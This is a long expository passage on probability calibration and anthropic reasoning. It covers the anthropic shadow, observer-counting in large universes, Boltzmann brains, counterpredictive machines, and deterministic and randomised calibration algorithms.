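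Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, and he knows that Q is 0.1. We can compare two values of P, one of which is the frequency he observed:

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 280 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 4 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

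The second row is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods is more typical of the higher risk. But Jack's survival is also evidence, and it favors the lower risk much more strongly. Thomas describes ignoring this evidence as base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. The chance that k eruptions occur in n periods and life survives them all is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏQᵏ. Qᵏ doesn't contain P, so the value of P that fits best is k/n, as it would be for k heads in n tosses of a coin. Thomas imagines a man who tosses a coin to measure its bias while his dog sometimes barks at heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

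Thomas argues that Jack should conclude that P is close to the observed frequency, even though Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past. He compares Jack with Jill, a Martian who studies the same record and is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth. Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so she should conclude that P is close to the observed frequency. Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth, and their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely under one value of P than another, so he should agree with her.

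Methods that try to correct for the anthropic shadow can lose information. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the rate of events such as vacuum decay, which would destroy every planet in the region. To avoid relying on our own survival, they used the fact that the Earth formed fairly late, and concluded that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas shows that treating survival as ordinary evidence in the same model raises this minimum to 4.5 billion years.

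The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* makes a similar calculation for nuclear war. If a dangerous world and a safer one were equally likely at the start, and humanity had a 1 percent chance of surviving the Cold War in the dangerous world and a 90 percent chance in the safer one, someone alive afterwards should give the dangerous world a probability of 1.1 percent.

For a single planet, Thomas's argument works, and calibration supports it. If half of all planets have a P of 1/2 and the other half have a P of 1/11, then about 72 of every 73 planets whose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods have a P of 1/11.

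The argument becomes harder in a universe with trillions of such planets, all with the same unknown P. Some planets will have survivors who find one eruption in 11 periods, whichever value P has. Somebody's survival is then no evidence about P, but my own survival still is if we count survivors, because there are 280 times as many of them when P is 1/11. So we need to know whether to count universes or the people in them.

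### One forecaster or nine

Suppose a fair coin determines how many forecasters a universe contains. There is one if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. All of them are in the same state of mind, and each gives a probability that the coin landed tails. In 100 typical universes, the numbers are:

| Coin | Universes | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50 | 50 |
| Tails | 50 | 450 |
| All | 100 | 500 |

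"Tails" is true in 50 percent of the universes and for 90 percent of the forecasters. The forecasters are all in the same state of mind, so they give the same number, which can't match both percentages.

The forecasting condition doesn't settle the matter. Every universe contains at least one forecaster, so conditioning on that fact changes nothing:

P(tails | at least one forecaster) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

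If we instead weight each universe by the number of forecasters in it, we get

(0.5 × 9) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9) = 0.9

Wolpert and Kinney's definition adds up the probabilities of histories. If we apply it here unchanged, each history counts once, and the calibrated forecast is 50 percent. An examiner could instead check calibration as Dawid described, from a collection of forecasts and outcomes. If every forecaster submits one forecast, 90 percent of the forecasts come from universes where the coin landed tails, but that share falls to 50 percent if the examiner accepts only one forecast per universe.

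Which forecast is more accurate also depends on whether we count every forecaster or count each universe once. If we count every forecaster, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent and 0.09 for a forecast of 90 percent. If we count each universe once, the gap for 90 percent rises to 0.41, while the gap for 50 percent stays at 0.25.

Betting doesn't provide an independent answer either. Suppose a ticket costs 70p and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If each forecaster buys one, the 450 in the tails universes gain 30p each and the 50 in the heads universes lose 70p each, for a total gain of £100. If the forecasters in each universe share a single ticket, the 50 tails universes gain 30p each and the 50 heads universes lose 70p each, for a total loss of £20. A forecaster who cares about the total should act as if the probability of tails were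 90 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, with repeated awakenings in place of copies. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first awakening. Each time, they ask her for the probability of heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, since the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" say 1/3, because in 100 runs she wakes about 50 times after heads and 100 times after tails, so about a third of her awakenings follow heads.

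### First-person and third-person probabilities

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) defends counting forecasters. The paper is about cosmology, where some theories imply that we can see only a tiny fraction of the universe and that physical constants vary between regions. A universe that large may contain many observers with exactly the same information. A theory can assign a probability to each complete universe, but an experimenter can't learn from it which of these observers she is, so it doesn't directly determine what she should expect to see.

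They therefore distinguish two kinds of probability, using terms from earlier work by the physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle. A third-person probability describes the universe as if someone could see all of it from outside. In the coin example, the third-person probability of tails is 50 percent. A first-person probability is what a particular observer inside the universe should expect, given how she came to be observing it.

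An observer's information changes over time, so the unit of counting is an observer-instant, one observer at one moment. The observer's subjective state is everything she believes at that moment about herself and her surroundings. These beliefs can be false, like the memories of Wolpert and Kinney's scientist.

To calculate a first-person probability, Azhar and colleagues imagine using the theory to write a very long list of complete universes, in which each possible universe appears in proportion to its third-person probability. They then find every observer-instant on the list in the relevant subjective state. Their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference tells the observer to reason as if someone had picked her observer-instant at random from these, with equal chances for all. For a statement A and a subjective state S, her probability is

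p(A | S) = Σ P(U) n(U, S, A) / Σ P(U) n(U, S)

The sums are over all possible universes U. P(U) is the third-person probability of U, n(U, S) is the number of observer-instants in U that are in state S, and n(U, S, A) is the number of those for which A is true.

In one example, one universe has probability 1/3 and another has probability 2/3. The first contains one observer in the relevant state, and she will have a heart attack within a day. The second contains two, and one of them will. On a list of 300 universes, about 100 are of the first kind and contain 100 such observers, while about 200 are of the second kind and contain 400. Of these 500 observers, 300 will have a heart attack, 100 in the first kind of universe and 200 in the second, so the first-person probability is 60 percent. If each universe counted equally regardless of how many observers it had, the answer would be 1/3 + 2/3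 × 1/2, or about 67 percent.

This rule is designed to produce calibration by forecaster. If everyone in state S uses the formula and the theory is correct, the share of them for whom the event happens equals the probability they state. For the coin, the formula gives 90 percent.

Azhar and colleagues leave open whether an observer who stays in the same subjective state for twice as long as another should count twice. They consider only finite universes, because in an infinite one the share of observers can depend on the order in which we count them.

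### Why should a forecaster use the share?

The formula gives the share of forecasters in a given state for whom an event happens. Showing that each of them should adopt that share as her own probability takes a further argument. Azhar and colleagues begin with an example from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin. At a conference, 80 percent of the people are wearing white hats and 20 percent black ones, and nobody can see their own. Everyone has to bet £100 on the colour of their hat. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80 percent win, compared with about half if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7 percent of those who always bet on white are ahead.

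An appendix applies the same reasoning to experiments. Observers in a known universe, all in the same subjective state, measure a quantity with a typical error of 1 percent. One group assumes that its results are typical, while the other assumes, without evidence, that its results tend to be 10 percent too high, and corrects for this. An observer in the first group has about a 95 percent chance of a best estimate within 2 percent of the truth, compared with about 3 in 10¹⁵ in the second. The 10 percent is an extreme choice, but any correction made without evidence will bias the estimates. Azhar and colleagues conclude that assuming typicality maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions.

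This is a good argument for treating all the observers in one universe equally, but it doesn't show how to compare universes with different numbers of observers. If every forecaster in the coin example makes the same guess, whether heads or tails, they are all right in half of the universes and all wrong in the other half, so the expected fraction who are right is 50 percent. Tails does better only if we compare the expected number of correct forecasters, which is 4.5 per universe for tails and 0.5 for heads, but that comparison assumes that the number of forecasters should matter, which is what we are trying to decide.

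A second appendix deals with this by numbering the observers in each universe, in any order. It makes two assumptions:

- An observer who knows which universe she is in, but not her number, should think that all the numbers in that universe are equally likely.
- An observer who knows her number, but not which universe she is in, should use the third-person probabilities of the universes that contain someone with that number.

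Suppose one of our forecasters learns that she is number 1. Both kinds of universe have a number 1, so by the second assumption heads and tails are equally likely for her. By the first assumption, if the coin landed tails, she was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9. So before she learned her number, there were ten equally likely possibilities, "heads and number 1" and "tails" with each number from 1 to 9. The coin landed tails in nine of them, so the probability of tails was 90 percent. This generalises the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that the probability of heads is 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, with her number in place of the day of the week.

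Someone who prefers 50 percent has to reject one of these assumptions, with strange consequences. If she accepts the first, she should become 90 percent confident of heads on learning that she is number 1, because that was certain if the coin landed heads but had only one chance in nine if it landed tails. Now suppose that number 1 is always created first, and a coin toss the next day determines whether the other eight are created. Before the toss, she would be 90 percent confident that a fair coin will land heads.

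She could avoid this by saying 50 percent both before and after she learns her number. Philosophers call this the double-halfer view in the Sleeping Beauty problem. She would have to deny that evidence about who she is or what time it is can bear on what the world is like, even when that evidence is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Thomas keeps the part of this that matters most in practice, which is that a person who knows who she is should use the known chances for an ordinary coin toss, however the toss affects the number of people. He cares much less about what she should have believed in the bizarre situation of not knowing who, where or when she was. An earlier paper, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021), develops the connection between belief and chance into a single principle for Sleeping Beauty and reasoning about our place in the universe.

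Weighting by number has its own problem, which Nick Bostrom called the presumptuous philosopher problem. If theories with more observers deserve more belief, a philosopher could make any theory almost certain by adding the claim that it produces an enormous number of people. Azhar and colleagues avoid this because they weight by number only when calculating what a given theory predicts, not when comparing theories.

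But it can be hard to tell these situations apart. Suppose there is no coin, and one theory of physics implies one forecaster while a rival theory implies nine. If we start out thinking the theories are equally likely, the odds stay even despite the different numbers of forecasters. If someone combines them into a single theory that gives each possibility a 50 percent chance, the odds become nine to one in favor of nine forecasters. Calibration gives some reason to treat the two cases differently. A coin's chances describe how often each result occurs across a set of universes, so there are results to count. Even odds between two theories may describe only our ignorance, and there need not be any set of universes in which each theory is true half the time.

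### Astronomers and citizens

The coin example has one forecaster in some universes and nine in others. *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2007) describes a single universe in which two groups should give different probabilities for the same measurement. This universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilisations, and nobody knows which kind they live in. Each civilisation has exactly one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal the civilisation's size.

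Suppose large civilisations have nine million citizens and small ones have one million. Half of astronomers live in large civilisations, so an astronomer should assign a 50 percent probability to living in one. But 90 percent of ordinary citizens live in large civilisations, so a citizen should say 90 percent. Both understand the whole arrangement and are waiting for the same result. They differ only in what they know about themselves, and each is calibrated among people in the same position.

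If the citizens ask their astronomer for advice, she should tell them to use 90 percent, although her own probability is 50 percent. An answer of 90 percent is the best advice for most of the people who will receive it. If she befriends one citizen, his probability should fall to 50 percent, because each civilisation has one such friend, whatever its size, and a citizen of a large civilisation is therefore less likely to be the friend.

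A calibrated probability can therefore depend on how the forecaster came to be asked. Garriga and Vilenkin add that the same person might use 90 percent for a private bet and 50 percent when betting on behalf of her whole civilisation, which makes only one bet, as with the shared ticket.

### Are we typical?

In every example so far, a forecaster treats herself as a random member of some group. Hartle and Srednicki object in *Are We Typical?* (2007) that no physical process picked us at random from any group. They use the term "selection fallacy" for reasoning as if such a process had occurred, and point out that humans are not typical of many groups they belong to, such as compact objects with masses between 10 and 100 kilograms.

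Hartle and Srednicki's best-known example concerns Jupiter. One theory says that intelligent beings live in its atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, and another says that there are none. If we should expect to be typical intelligent beings, the fact that we are human is strong evidence against the first theory. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, supposes that the theories start out equally likely and that, under the first, over 99 percent of intelligent beings are Jovians. The probability that Jovians exist then drops below 1 percent without anyone having looked at Jupiter, which Hartle and Srednicki rightly consider absurd.

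They proposed using only the fact that the universe contains at least one instance of our data, which our observations establish for certain. Their model is a universe with many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose that each cycle has a 1 percent chance of containing an observer, and we see red. In one theory, all 100,000 cycles are red, and in another, only 1,000 are. Under the second theory, the chance that at least one observer sees red is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. So our observation barely distinguishes the theories, although nearly every observer in the second would see blue. If we assumed that we were typical observers, it would favour the first theory by 100 to 1.

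Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, accepted that this rule is too weak for very large universes. They replaced it with two assumptions, a theory of the universe and a "xerographic distribution", which gives, for each copy of our data, the probability that we are that copy. Under a uniform distribution we are typical, and under other distributions we are special in some way. They want to test these assumptions against observations like any others.

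That is the best version of their case, because calibration is a property of a group. In the coin example, a forecast of 90 percent is calibrated across all 500 forecasters, but it is badly wrong for the 50 who are alone in their universes, and none of them can tell that she is one of the 50. We can't conclude anything about her from the fact that the rule works for the group. Before his work with Guth and Namjoo, Azhar also argued in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) that we can't simply assume we are typical, and that this assumption doesn't always give our observations the highest likelihood.

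However, the Jupiter example doesn't refute the principle that Azhar and colleagues now defend, because that principle applies only to observers in the same subjective state, and humans already know they aren't Jovians. Carroll similarly recommends conditioning on everything we know about ourselves.

Azhar and colleagues also change the story so that the reasoning does apply. In this version, "Jovians" are people on Earth with a gene that has no noticeable effects. Under one theory, 100 billion people have the gene and 100 million don't, and under the other, nobody has it. A patient takes an antibiotic that cures people with the gene but makes everyone else worse, and he gets worse. The chance of this was 1 in 1,001 under the first theory and 100 percent under the second, so his getting worse is strong evidence against the first. Nobody would find that conclusion absurd, because the patient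 has learned something new about himself.

Garriga and Vilenkin answer the original example differently. If the first theory has 99 Jovians for every human, it has 100 times as many observers as there would be without Jovians. For the sake of argument, they assume that existing at all is evidence for the theory with more observers, by a factor of 100. Learning that one is human then favours the other theory by the same factor, which returns the odds to their original value. This works, but it relies on the same kind of assumption that leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem.

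The charge of a selection fallacy is also weaker than it looks. In another thought experiment from Azhar and colleagues, someone makes five clones of a sleeping man, destroys the original, and puts the clones in identical rooms. Each clone has two numbers from 1 to 5, one given by the order in which the clones were created and the other assigned at random. Suppose a correct guess wins $10 and a wrong one costs $1. The experimenters repeat the procedure on every clone, for 100 rounds in all. By the end, 99.77 percent of the clones are ahead on their bets about the random number, and the same percentage are ahead on their bets about creation order. If they saw the two lists of past numbers without labels, they couldn't tell which was random. A clone willing to bet on one number therefore has no good reason to refuse a bet on the other.

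Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, finds a technical problem with using only the existence of our data to test theories. The probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations should add up to 1. But in a large universe with both colours, it may be nearly certain that someone sees red and nearly certain that someone sees blue. Those two probabilities add up to almost 2 because they don't describe alternative results of one observation. Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory isn't wrong just because it makes us atypical. Such a theory only makes our observations less likely.

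*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies more directly that people can check their typicality in a few minutes by comparing their personal data with the world population's. This comparison shows that most people are typical humans in most respects, which few would dispute, but it can't show how typical we are among observers we have no data on.

The main difficulty for Srednicki and Hartle is how much freedom their distributions allow. If a million people each toss a coin 20 times, there is a better than even chance that someone gets 20 heads, but none of them should expect to be that person. Yet one of them could predict 20 heads for himself by choosing a suitable xerographic distribution. Likewise, a theory of a large enough universe could "predict" almost any temperature for the background radiation we observe, as long as we assumed that we live in one of the rare places that have it. Srednicki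 and Hartle can give such distributions a low prior probability, but then they rely on those priors to rule out most of what the assumption of typicality ruled out before.

### Boltzmann brains

Counting everyone in the same subjective state means also counting what physicists call Boltzmann brains, which is much harder to accept. These are working brains, complete with false memories of a life on Earth, that form by chance. In the standard model of cosmology, the universe keeps expanding until it is nearly empty, but its temperature stays slightly above absolute zero. Random fluctuations will occasionally bring matter together into larger objects and, extremely rarely, into one of these brains. If the empty period lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber the ordinary observers in any given subjective state.

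Suppose such a theory is true, and a woman sitting in her kitchen predicts that the kitchen will still be there in a minute. Nearly all the observers in her subjective state are isolated brains that are about to dissolve, so the calibrated probability is close to zero. Going back to one vote per universe wouldn't help her, because a single universe contains both ordinary observers and isolated brains. The problem therefore arises even if we know which universe is real.

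When the minute passes and the kitchen is still there, she might conclude that the theory is false, just as the patient did with his antibiotic. But if the theory is true, she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, and her memory of the past minute is as unreliable as all her other memories. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable" because nobody could believe them on good grounds if they were true.

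Azhar and colleagues agree, and think we should reject these theories because they are useless for science, even though we can't show that they are false. Suppose all observers are ordinary under one theory, while under another only a tiny fraction q of those in my subjective state are ordinary. The probability that the second theory is true and I am an ordinary observer is q times the theory's prior probability, so there is almost no chance that the theory is true and I can do science with it.

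Srednicki and Hartle would keep such a theory and add the assumption that we live near a big bang, where ordinary observers are more common. That assumption gives the woman a sensible forecast about her kitchen, but the forecast is no longer calibrated among everyone in her subjective state. She also can't use her past success to show that she belongs to the ordinary minority, because her memory of that success is part of the subjective state she shares with the Boltzmann brains.

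## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

In the cases so far, a forecast could be evidence about an event but never changed whether the event happened. The signal at the observatory would have been the same whatever number the scientist wrote down. A forecast can change the event if something reads the forecast and acts on it.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. Such a counterpredictive machine is easy to build with two bulbs and some wiring, or as a short program that prints 0 when the user types 1 and 1 when the user types 0.

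The box seems to conflict with determinism, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. This intelligence should predict the flash correctly, because it knows everything that determines the flash. But if it has to feed its prediction to the box, the wiring guarantees that the prediction will be wrong.

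### Why there is no contradiction

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, resolve the conflict by separating two kinds of predictability. External predictability means an observer outside the universe could predict everything in it, while embedded predictability means some part of the universe could. Determinism implies external but not embedded predictability.

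The argument uses a predictor that has to print a number P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time. Later, a machine reads P and performs an action A, also 0 or 1, such that A = not-P. The prediction succeeds if P = A, but that would require P = not-P, which is impossible.

The laws still determine both the predictor's output P and the machine's action A. Suppose the predictor prints 0 by default whenever its calculation fails to settle on an answer. Then it prints 0 and the machine does 1. An outside observer who knows the initial state and the laws can work this out and correctly predict 1. Her prediction is separate from P and A, so she can set it equal to A. The embedded predictor's only prediction is P, and nothing guarantees that the laws make P equal to A.

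The embedded predictor can even work out that it will print 0 and that the machine will then do 1. But it can't correct its answer by printing 1, because the machine would then do 0. Its prediction could be right if it were hidden from the machine.

Wolpert and Kinney define calibration using the probability of green among the histories in which the predictor gives the answer being assessed. That probability is 0 when the predictor predicts green and 1 when it predicts red, so neither answer is calibrated. The predictor can avoid being wrong only by giving no answer, and then the forecasting condition never holds.

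Rummens and Cuypers also describe a fatalist machine, which reads the prediction and does whatever is predicted, so every prediction comes true. A predictor can also be forced into error without a separate machine. Ismael asks a predictor whether the next answer on its own screen will be "no", and either answer is wrong. If she asks whether the next answer will be "yes", either answer is right.

Most forecasts avoid the problem because their effects are too small to matter. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but Rummens and Cuypers point out that she can ignore it when calculating the planet's orbit. Ismael gives elections and stock markets as examples where forecasters can't ignore the effects of their forecasts.

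### Rival diagnoses

The philosopher Michael Scriven started much of the debate with a 1965 paper in which he argued that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability. In his version, a person has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction without being shown it, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information can't imply what the person will do, but this doesn't follow, because an outside observer can infer the action from the same information. His example shows only that the predictor can't announce the right answer. It also doesn't depend on anything specific to humans or free will, since a box with two bulbs behaves the same way.

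Other philosophers thought the result depended on speed. If the predictor calculates faster than the machine, it can anticipate the machine's response, then the machine's response to that, and so on, until the machine runs out of time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the predictor has to answer at a fixed time, early enough for the machine to react. A predictor that waits until the machine can no longer react could be right, but it would hardly be making a prediction. Their reply is convincing for any machine that reads the answer, because such a machine can wait for the answer instead of calculating it.

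Ismael's own diagnosis starts with the limits on what an embedded predictor can know. However many past events it has learned about, the laws allow different futures unless those events are all there are, because another object might interfere. No collection of local observations can establish that nothing has been left out. Special relativity tightens this limit, since tomorrow's events depend partly on signals from places so distant that nothing from there could have reached us by today. Ismael concludes that determinism never implied that a Laplacean intelligence could exist inside the universe.

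This is a good reason to doubt that such an intelligence could exist, but it doesn't explain why predictions about the box fail. The flash depends only on an input that the predictor itself supplies, so knowing more about distant stars wouldn't help. The other half of Ismael's account explains the failure better. Any calculation of the flash has to include the predictor's own prediction, so the prediction interferes with the event it describes.

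Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict an outcome while also acting to make the prediction false. In his view, it shows nothing about determinism. He adds that pressing a green button counts as predicting green only because people interpret it that way, and that much of the mystery disappears if we describe the events in purely physical terms.

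If we swap the labels on the buttons, the same wiring turns the box into a fatalist machine, and every prediction is right. So Syrakos is right that the physics contains no paradox. But an examiner who checks calibration has to decide in advance what each answer means, and then the predictor is wrong every time.

### Can the forecaster say 50 percent?

A predictor might try to escape by forecasting 50 percent instead of committing to either colour. That forecast has no opposite, so the machine needs a new rule. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) uses a simple one, in which the event happens if and only if the forecast is below 50 percent.

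The construction that Oakes published in 1985 is gentler, because the event still depends partly on chance. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, the event has probability x + 1/2. If x is above 1/2, the event has probability 1 − x. The two rules give these results:

| Forecast | Frequency under the threshold rule | Gap | Probability under Oakes's rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90 points | 60% | 50 points |
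| 30% | 100% | 70 points | 80% | 50 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50 points | 100% | 50 points |
| 51% | 0% | 51 points | 49% | 2 points |
| 80% | 0% | 80 points | 20% | 60 points |

Under the threshold rule, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Under Oakes's rule, no forecast is exactly right, but someone who says 51 percent every day is off by only two points, and someone who says 50.1 percent is off by even less. Oakes's argument requires only that every forecast be off by some amount. A continuous reaction function always has a fixed point, but these two functions jump at 1/2 and have none.

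Learning from the record doesn't help either. The earlier forecaster who treats the days as tosses of a biased coin says (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r events in n days. Against the threshold rule, he begins with 1/2, and the event doesn't happen. He then says 1/3, and it does. His next forecasts are 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. The event never happens on odd-numbered days, when he says exactly 50 percent, and always happens on even-numbered days, when he says slightly less.

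The argument applies to any deterministic forecaster. He computes each forecast from the past, so a machine that knows his method can compute it too. Foster and Hart point out that it then makes no difference whether the machine sees the forecast or works it out. A sealed envelope therefore protects him only if the machine doesn't know his method.

A Bayesian also can't solve the problem by adding the machine's rule to his hypotheses. If he were certain of the rule and forecast 30 percent, he would be certain that the event was about to happen, so he should have forecast 100 percent. But if he forecast 100 percent, he would be certain that the event wouldn't happen.

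Dawid's reply to Oakes was titled *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*. The title is fair if inference means a method guaranteed to work whatever the data are. Dawid's theorem still holds, because it concerns only what a forecaster expects. A forecaster who faces the machine will keep expecting to be calibrated, even though the machine makes his forecast wrong every day.

### Forecasting at random

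In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra treat forecasting as a game against nature. Nature can keep a forecaster miscalibrated if she can't choose her forecasts at random, but randomising gives her a method for making her calibration error as small as she likes in the long run, whatever nature does.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an unusually simple proof for events that either happen or don't. The forecaster chooses from a grid of forecasts, such as 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 percent. For each forecast, she keeps a running total of the number of times the event has happened on days with that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. If she has said 40 percent on 50 days and the event happened on 26 of them, the total for 40 percent is 26 − 20, or +6. She wants all the totals to stay small compared with the number of days, so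 she tries to limit the sum of their squares.

Suppose the total is +6 for 40 percent and −3 for 50 percent. If she says 40 percent and the event happens, the 40 percent total rises to 6.6 and the sum of the squared totals rises by 7.56. If she says 50 percent and the event doesn't happen, the 50 percent total falls to −3.5 and the sum rises by 3.25. An opponent who knew which number she would choose could always make her record worse.

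She therefore says 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3. These probabilities balance the totals, because 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 3 = 0. The change in the sum of squares is twice the old total times the new error, plus the square of the new error. The average of total times error is

- 1/3 × 6 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.2 if the event happens,
- −1/3 × 6 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it doesn't.

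The opponent's choice does not affect this average. The remaining 0.2 comes from the distance between the two forecasts, so a finer grid reduces it. The squares of the new errors add at most 1 a day, which is too little to matter in the long run.

She can always find such a pair unless some forecast's total is exactly zero, in which case she can use that forecast. The total for 0 percent can't be negative, since the event can't happen less than 0 percent of the time, and the total for 100 percent can't be positive. If no total is zero, the sign must therefore change between two neighbouring forecasts. With a slight change to the method, the long-run error is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or half a percentage point on a grid of whole percentages.

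Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster uses only her past errors and never tries to work out what will happen next. Her calibration is therefore no evidence that she understands the weather or the machine. The same is true of the neighbour who always states the base rate, but the forecaster's method also works when there is no stable base rate.

### What the machine is allowed to see

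The proof assumes that the opponent chooses before learning which number the forecaster drew, though he may know everything else. In the standard game described in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), the opponent sees the probability that the forecaster will choose each number. He then chooses a probability for the event, and the forecast and the outcome are drawn simultaneously.

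Ismael's box doesn't meet this condition, because it reads the number the forecaster announces. It makes the event happen if she draws 40 percent, but not if she draws 50 percent. Over 300 days with the probabilities above, the event would happen on all of the about 100 days when she says 40 percent and on none of the about 200 days when she says 50 percent. Randomising doesn't help her, because the machine responds to the number she has already drawn. Similarly, choosing at random in rock, paper, scissors works only if the other player can't see your hand before he moves.

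For an embedded predictor, the random draw is a physical event inside the universe, so keeping it secret requires that no trace of it reach the machine before the machine acts. In a deterministic universe the draw has earlier causes, and the machine must also be unable to work it out from them. If a computer generates the "random" numbers from a known starting value, the machine can run the same program and get the same numbers. Rummens and Cuypers observe about Scriven's version that a shared causal history can be enough for one system to defy another, even if no message passes between them after the prediction.

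Randomising can therefore work against a machine that uses the forecaster's method to predict her answer, but not against one that acts after she has answered. The same distinction matters for the oracles that randomise in Solomonoff induction.

*Faster online calibration without randomization* replaces the random draw with a different scoring rule. The forecaster names two nearby numbers, and the examiner scores her on whichever is closer to the outcome. She doesn't have to keep anything secret, but she also doesn't commit to a single forecast.

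### Tests that ignore tiny differences

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found another solution in 2004, which they called weak calibration. It keeps the forecasts deterministic and changes the test. The ordinary test puts any two different forecasts in separate groups, even 49.99 percent and 50.01 percent. Weak calibration uses only continuous tests, which give nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts.

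Let pₜ be the forecast on day t, and let aₜ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A test is a continuous function w that gives each forecast a weight. The forecaster passes if, for every such function,

(1/T) Σ w(pₜ)(aₜ − pₜ)

goes to zero as the number of days T increases. One possible test gives full weight to a forecast of 50 percent, less weight to forecasts further away, and none to those below 45 or above 55. Ordinary calibration would instead use a function that is 1 at exactly 50 percent and 0 everywhere else, which isn't continuous.

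Foster and Hart study a closely related standard, smooth calibration, and give an example of how lenient it is. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01 percent on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99 percent on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. She is badly miscalibrated by the ordinary test, since it rained on 5 percent of the first group of days and 80 percent of the second. A smooth test combines the groups, which gives 90 rainy days out of 300, or 30 percent.

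The same leniency lets a forecaster cope with the threshold rule. She says 50.01 percent on odd-numbered days and 49.99 percent on even-numbered ones. The machine makes the event happen only on the even-numbered days, so it happens half the time, and all her forecasts are close to 50 percent. She can't say 50 percent every day, because then the event would never happen.

This trick works only against that rule. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can achieve smooth calibration against any opponent, including one that reads each forecast before acting. The method uses data from only a fixed number of recent days.

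The running totals help to explain why this is possible. With continuous tests, the total is a continuous function of the forecast, so it is either zero somewhere or has the same sign everywhere. If it is zero somewhere, the forecaster announces a forecast for which it is zero. If it is positive everywhere, she says 100 percent, and if it is negative everywhere, she says 0 percent. In these last two cases, her next error will be zero or have the opposite sign to the total, so the product of the two can't be positive. In the earlier example, a straight line from +6 at 40 percent to −3 at 50 percent crosses zero at 46.7 percent. If she announces that number, the product of total and error is zero whatever the machine does, so she doesn't need to keep her forecast secret. The number is also the average of the two forecasts she would otherwise have chosen between at random, weighted by their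 probabilities, so with the random method she in effect rounds the deterministic forecast up or down and keeps the direction secret.

For events with more than two outcomes, a fixed-point theorem replaces this crossing argument. Foster and Hart see the main division in the subject as between ordinary calibration, which relies on the minimax theorem of game theory and random forecasts, and continuous calibration, which relies on fixed points and can be deterministic.

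They argue that little is lost by using the weaker standard, because a sensible person's behaviour shouldn't change abruptly between forecasts of 49.99 and 50.01 percent. That is reasonable for ordinary weather, where a wrong decision near the threshold does little harm, but it can fail completely against the machine. Suppose the event is rain, and someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent. With the alternating forecasts, he carries it on every dry day and leaves it at home on every wet one. But anyone who knows the machine's rule can predict the weather perfectly from the last decimal place of the forecast.

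### How fast can the error shrink?

These guarantees concern the long run, so it matters how many days they take to hold. Researchers usually measure ordinary calibration error by finding the gap, for each forecast value, between the number of events that happened and the number the forecast implied, then adding up the gaps. If this total grows more slowly than the number of days T, the average error per day goes to zero. Against a machine that reads the forecast and follows the threshold rule, the total is always at least T/2.

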